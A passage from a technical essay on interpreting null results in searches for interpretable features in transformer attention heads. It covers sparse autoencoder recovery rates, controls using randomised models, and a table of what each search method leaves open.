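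When every planted feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE types recovered almost none, though they reconstructed about two thirds of the variance. For one of these types, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

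If a method recovers 9% of real features and has a false-positive rate of 10%, a failed search is almost no evidence against a feature's existence: a prior probability of 0.7 stays at about 0.70. These rates may not apply to GPT-2's heads, because the experiment planted features in random directions and made them occur independently of each other. Kissane and colleagues also used an older type of SAE that the experiment did not include. Still, the result is a strong reason not to infer a high detection rate from good reconstruction, especially for rare features.

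Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made the artificial data more realistic by letting features occur together and depend on more general ones. They found the same gap between reconstruction quality and feature quality. The number of features an SAE may use at once also affected the features' recall and precision. S and F therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of this number, and a null result at one setting may not hold at another.

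*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses controls to test SAE evaluation measures. Its 35 SAEs have 4,096 dictionary entries each and were trained on data with 16,384 planted features, so an SAE with one planted feature per entry must miss three quarters of them. The controls are an "oracle", which has the true directions and activations of 4,096 features, and damaged SAEs with random weights or shuffled directions. A measure that gives the oracle and the damaged SAEs similar scores cannot be used to decide whether a search has failed.

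Researchers could also plant a rule in GPT-2 itself by adding one simple piece to a head's QK matrix and another to its OV matrix. The head would then attend from one chosen feature to another and write a known direction. Someone who does not know which head contains the rule would search for it. Repeating this with weaker and rarer rules would directly measure how often the search finds rules in attention heads, including heads that already have other roles.

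#### Untrained and shuffled models

Testing a search method for false positives requires a model that has nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. For the random versions, they used the weights from before training, and also replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with and without keeping the trained token embeddings.

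For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on examples. It then used the description to judge whether the feature fired on the marked tokens in new examples. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models, which are closer in size to GPT-2 small.

The researchers included another control to check that the scores could be low. They ran the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance. This suggests that the random models did so well because the same word always starts from the same vector, and random layers preserve enough of the difference between words for an SAE to learn features such as "this token is 'of'". Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers create sparse structure of their own. Their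 toy experiments gave some support to both explanations.

One measure did separate the models. For each feature, the researchers computed how its activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ, with t running over the tokens in the vocabulary

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in the top examples. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. The trained models therefore seemed to have more abstract features, although the description scores did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

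A null result is hard to interpret because the description score is a poor test of whether a head has learned anything. A high score could come from the text, and a low score could mean only that the head's features are too abstract for a short description. In this respect the score resembles the method in the last row of the first table. To apply the control to heads, researchers could train SAEs on the attention outputs of a randomised GPT-2 and have the same people judge features from the randomised and trained models without knowing which model each feature came from.

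Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they did the same with the encoder weights, which determine which texts activate each feature. A milder version let the directions move, but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or more. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and their scores on classification and editing tests were also close.

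Directions in the milder baseline can still partly align with true features. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times a random unit vector and 0.6 times a true unit-length feature at right angles to it satisfies the limit, and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Frozen random directions did much worse than learned ones when researchers tried to edit the names in the indirect-object task. So SAEs probably learn something useful, but the common measures are too weak to show how much.

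Other null models are useful for narrower questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists shuffled labels, random rotations of the activations, partly trained copies, and models with new random weights in only one block. To test a single head, one could randomise its weights and leave the rest of GPT-2 trained. If the same features appear in the randomised head's output, they probably come from the residual stream and not from anything the head learned.

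Such comparisons need few random copies. If b of B random copies score at least as high as the trained model, the probability of doing this well by chance is (b + 1)/(B + 1), so with 20 copies it can be as low as 1/21, just under 5%. Rotating saved activations takes almost no time, but Kissane and colleagues needed a night on one processor to train an SAE for one layer. At that rate, training SAEs for all 12 layers of 20 random copies would take 240 nights on that processor.

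#### New text and a description fixed in advance

A description of a feature has to be tested on text other than the examples it came from. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its descriptions on randomly chosen fragments of text, to check that the high scores did not depend on the strongest activations. According to the paper, this probably underrates sparse features, because a random fragment seldom activates them. The check can therefore make an interpretable feature look uninterpretable. To avoid this, a researcher can add new text that fits the description, along with similar text that does not.

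Settling on a description of a head before testing it stops researchers from adjusting the description to fit whatever the head does, and it makes a failed test informative. Kissane and colleagues predicted that L5H1 needs a longer match than L5H5 and then measured both on repeated random tokens. If L5H1 had attended just as strongly after one matching token, that would have been good evidence against their specific claim, whereas a report that they had looked at L5H1 and seen no pattern would not have been. Before searching, a researcher can likewise decide how much text to read, which properties to test, and what would count as finding nothing.

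This would be too strict for early exploration, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and *The Dead Salmons* exempts such work from its recommendations. But if an exploration is exempt, its failure is only a reason to try something else, and researchers should not later cite it as a test that the head failed.

### Two nulls in Anthropic's 2025 update

*Progress on Attention* contains two kinds of null result, one from testing a definite hypothesis and the other from a method that never worked well enough to test anything.

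Jermyn and colleagues had a specific hypothesis that attentional features have preferred output dimensions, with one for a skip-trigram and many for copying. They therefore expected to find small and large groups when they sorted the multi-token transcoder's features by their mixtures of heads. Instead, they found a smooth power-law curve, which persisted when they varied the number of groups over several orders of magnitude.

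The method might have hidden the effect, because each transcoder covered a single layer and a behaviour that spanned layers might have blurred the groups. They repeated the analysis with an SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers and got nearly the same curve. The grouping also passed a partial positive control, since it had put induction features together, along with features for predicting delimiters and for induction in code.

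This null result made the researchers less inclined to think that attentional features fall into separate families by dimension, but it is not conclusive. Both analyses used k-means, a clustering method that works best on compact groups of similar size, so they may share a weakness. Group size is also an indirect measure of dimension. An SAE tends to learn separate features for common tokens, and word frequencies roughly follow a power law, which together might be enough to produce a smooth curve. Planting features of two known dimensions and checking whether the analysis separates them would address both concerns.

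The other null result came from an earlier and more ambitious attempt to solve the whole problem at once with an attention replacement layer. The researchers trained a layer with many heads to imitate an original attention layer, and penalised it for using heads with high-rank QK and OV circuits. They hoped each new head would be one attentional feature. Some heads implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were "always somewhat messy".

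This could mean that attention has no clean units, but the team thought the most likely cause was poor optimisation. They had trouble scaling the layer efficiently to large numbers of heads. They also had many loss functions and settings to choose from and no clear measure for comparing them. S was unknown and possibly very low, so the messy result hardly changes the probability that clean units exist. The team still thought the approach could probably work.

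The replacement layers that He and colleagues built later somewhat support this diagnosis, because many of their units did have short descriptions. But the two designs differ too much for this to prove that better training would have fixed Anthropic's version.

Blaming the training can also protect any hypothesis from any failure, so it matters whether other evidence points the same way. In the same update, Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of single directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. They could not get the error below about a quarter of the variance while keeping the number of active pairs small. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more, however many, did not help.

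The researchers suspected a problem with the method's design rather than its training. A reasonable number of single-direction pairs may not be enough to describe attention. If the method had only lacked capacity, extra features should have reduced the error. The researchers did not rule out a training problem, but they moved on to pairs that use several dimensions on each side. Even if they are right about the design, the result is evidence against describing attention with single-direction pairs, not against interpretable attention in general. The induction features they did find were usually easy to interpret, including some for surnames and for words about directions in space.

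### What a null from each method leaves open

The entries below assume that the method has passed a positive control on similar features. Otherwise, a null result is at most weak evidence against any of these possibilities.

| Search method | What a null makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the top attention examples | One common, easily recognised rule for where the head attends | Rare roles, roles with weaker attention, and anything about what the head writes |
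| Scoring a named pattern, such as induction | That exact pattern on the test text | Looser or conditional versions, and every pattern without a score |
| Comparing a head with its average behaviour | Output that depends strongly on the particular context | Roles that follow ordinary token statistics, such as attending to the previous token |
| Reading singular vectors or token tables | A strong, direct mapping between related tokens | Roles that concern position or features from earlier layers, and features that are not at right angles |
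| Ablating one head | The model's dependence on that head alone, on the texts used | Roles that other heads can take over, and roles that those texts do not require |
| Path patching on one task | An effect along the tested route in that task | Other routes, other tasks, and effects that cancel |
| Training an SAE on attention outputs | A common feature with its own output direction | Rare features, features the SAE splits or merges, and the reason the head attends where it does |
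| Splitting attention scores into feature pairs | A few pairs from the dictionary that dominate the score | Features missing from the dictionary, and scores that depend on many small terms |
| Replacing a layer with small attention units | A clean division of that layer into units of the chosen form | Poor training, units of another form, and computations that span layers |
| Decomposing the weights | A few simple pieces of the weights that account for the head's behaviour on the training text | Roles that need many pieces, pieces that matter only on rare text, and groups of pieces that make sense only together |
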